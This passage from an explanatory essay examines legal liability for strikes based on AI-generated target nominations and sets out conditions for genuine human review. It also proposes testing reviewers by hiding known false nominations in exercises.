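A calculation supports Wolf's argument. Suppose the ordinary checks catch 80 per cent of false nominations. If analysts produce 50 false nominations in every 1,000, ten get through. If software produces 200 in every 1,000, the same checks let 40 through. The same checks therefore protect civilians equally well only if the nominations are equally good. If the software produced only 20 in every 1,000, four would get through, and Israel's argument would be much more convincing.

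The ICRC's rule against relying on the software's output alone is stricter than the wording of Article 57, which requires only what is feasible. A government could therefore argue that a ship's crew with seconds to react may act on a single automated warning. That argument would not work for the warehouse, where the major had time to ask for another source.

#### Crimes and other breaches

A state can break the rules on attack without any individual committing a war crime. An individual's criminal liability depends heavily on what they knew or intended, and courts have taken different approaches.

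Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. On this reading, an officer who approved names from a target list despite knowing that it was often wrong might be guilty.

The statute of the International Criminal Court criminalises "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The court's judges have interpreted the statute's general rule on intent to mean that recklessness is not enough. The major who skipped the check would probably escape conviction there if she honestly believed the warehouse held rockets. The United States and Israel have not joined the court, although it can sometimes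 try citizens of non-member countries.

The colonel is the person most to blame morally, but he might also escape conviction for a war crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that he knew or should have known about. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and the major's honest mistake may not be one. If it isn't, prosecutors would have to show that the colonel committed a crime himself.

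Military law can fill part of this gap, because many armed forces punish neglect of duty. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The crew had the coordinates of another building, but the aircraft's system directed them to an empty field, and they picked the hospital because it resembled the description of their target. U.S. military investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but said this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières disputed that a lack of intent settled the matter. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced criminal charges.

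States are also responsible for what their forces do. Under Additional Protocol I, a state whose forces violate the rules may have to pay compensation. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is a violation. If it isn't, the families of the furniture workers may have no legal claim under these rules, even if investigators find many faults in the display.

### Five conditions for a real decision

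Whether an officer's approval is a real decision depends on the circumstances. An armed force could check five of them before relying on it.

- Enough time: the officer can finish the checks that might change her answer. If the full drone video takes nine minutes to watch and she has five, she does not have enough time, even if five minutes is generous for other targets.
- Independent evidence: she can consult at least one source that the software did not use, and can open the original observations behind the sources it did use.
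- Knowledge of the system's limits: she knows how often the software is wrong about this kind of target in this area, and how it usually goes wrong. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.
- Authority to refuse without penalty: she has no quota, and a refusal does not count against her in a performance review.
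- Ability to stop the attack: someone keeps watching the target after she approves the strike, and she can reach the crew until they release the weapon.

Article 57 contains the duty to cancel an attack. The ICRC's recommendations cover time, cross-checking and training, but do not mention protecting an officer who refuses to proceed. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but that is little help to an officer who only thinks the evidence is weak.

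An officer's right to refuse a target also offers little protection if a superior can keep asking other officers. If five officers judge independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of approving a particular bad target, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will approve it (1 − 0.8⁵). To prevent this, a force could require new evidence before anyone resubmits a rejected target, and show the next officer the reasons for the refusal.

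Every condition matters, because a failure in one can undo the benefit of meeting the others. For example, an officer who has excellent evidence but must meet a quota may approve a strike against her own judgement.

Some attacks can't meet the first condition. A crew defending a ship against a missile, for example, may have only seconds. The real decision then comes earlier, when somebody sets the waters in which, and the kinds of object against which, the crew may use the system that quickly. Investigators should examine that earlier decision rather than treat the last button press as a considered judgement.

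### Testing scrutiny with hidden errors

If an armed force announced that its reviewers reject 10 per cent of nominations, that figure alone would prove little about how well they review. Even if 10 per cent of the nominations are false, the reviewers may be catching every one, or they may be rejecting sound nominations and approving false ones. A rejection rate of 1 per cent might be excellent if very few nominations on the list are false, but terrible if many are.

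A better test is to hide known errors in an exercise, as in the officers' trial of the van software, but on a larger scale. The organisers prepare 1,000 nominations, including 50 they know to be false, and shuffle them. In this invented example, two reviewers reject the same share of nominations.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| False nominations rejected, out of 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Sound nominations rejected, out of 950 | 60 | 95 |
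| Total rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Share of approved nominations that are false | 1.1% | 5% |

Reviewer A scrutinises the target nominations carefully, but Reviewer B rejects 10 per cent of the false ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones, as he would on average by drawing lots. Five per cent of the nominations were false before his review, and 5 per cent of those he approves are false, so his review did not make the list more accurate, however hard he worked.

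A third reviewer might reject only five nominations, all of them false. That is better than drawing lots, because every rejection is correct, but 45 false nominations still get through. The organisers therefore need to count both kinds of rejection.

Fifty hidden errors are enough to show that Reviewer A detects more errors than Reviewer B. Allowing for chance, Reviewer A's true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent, and Reviewer B's between 4 and 21 per cent. The test is too small, however, to show that a reviewer who catches 40 errors is better than one who catches 35.

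The total number of errors caught can also conceal a reviewer's failure to spot one kind. Suppose the organisers use ten examples each of five kinds of error, such as outdated records, repeated sources and phones that have changed hands. One reviewer might catch 40 by finding eight of each kind, while another might catch 40 by finding all of four kinds and none of the fifth. The second reviewer may be dangerous in a war where the fifth kind is common.

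At a realistic pace of 12 minutes per nomination, one person would need 200 hours to complete the test. Twenty reviewers sharing the list would need ten hours each, but each would see only two or three false nominations on average, so the result would describe the team but provide almost no information about any one reviewer.

Even a good result leaves several things untested:

- The organisers can hide only errors they have thought of. They may also have wrongly classed some of the 950 other nominations as sound, so a reviewer who rejects one of them could be right.
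- People may look harder when they know they are in an exercise. They also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so a reviewer who catches 40 when 5 per cent are false may do worse when 0.5 per cent are.
- The test covers only what reaches the screen. It does not show whether the threshold was sensible or whether the list left out better targets.
- It works best for factual errors. The organisers know that a shop is a shop, but nobody has an agreed answer for how many civilian deaths would be excessive.
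- A reviewer may reject false nominations in an exercise but approve them in a war, with an impatient commander standing behind her.

Planting errors in real work would avoid the problem that people behave differently in exercises. Airport security software already does this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. In targeting, the force would have to remove every planted false nomination before anyone assigned a weapon to it, because even one that slipped through could lead to a strike on a real address and kill people.
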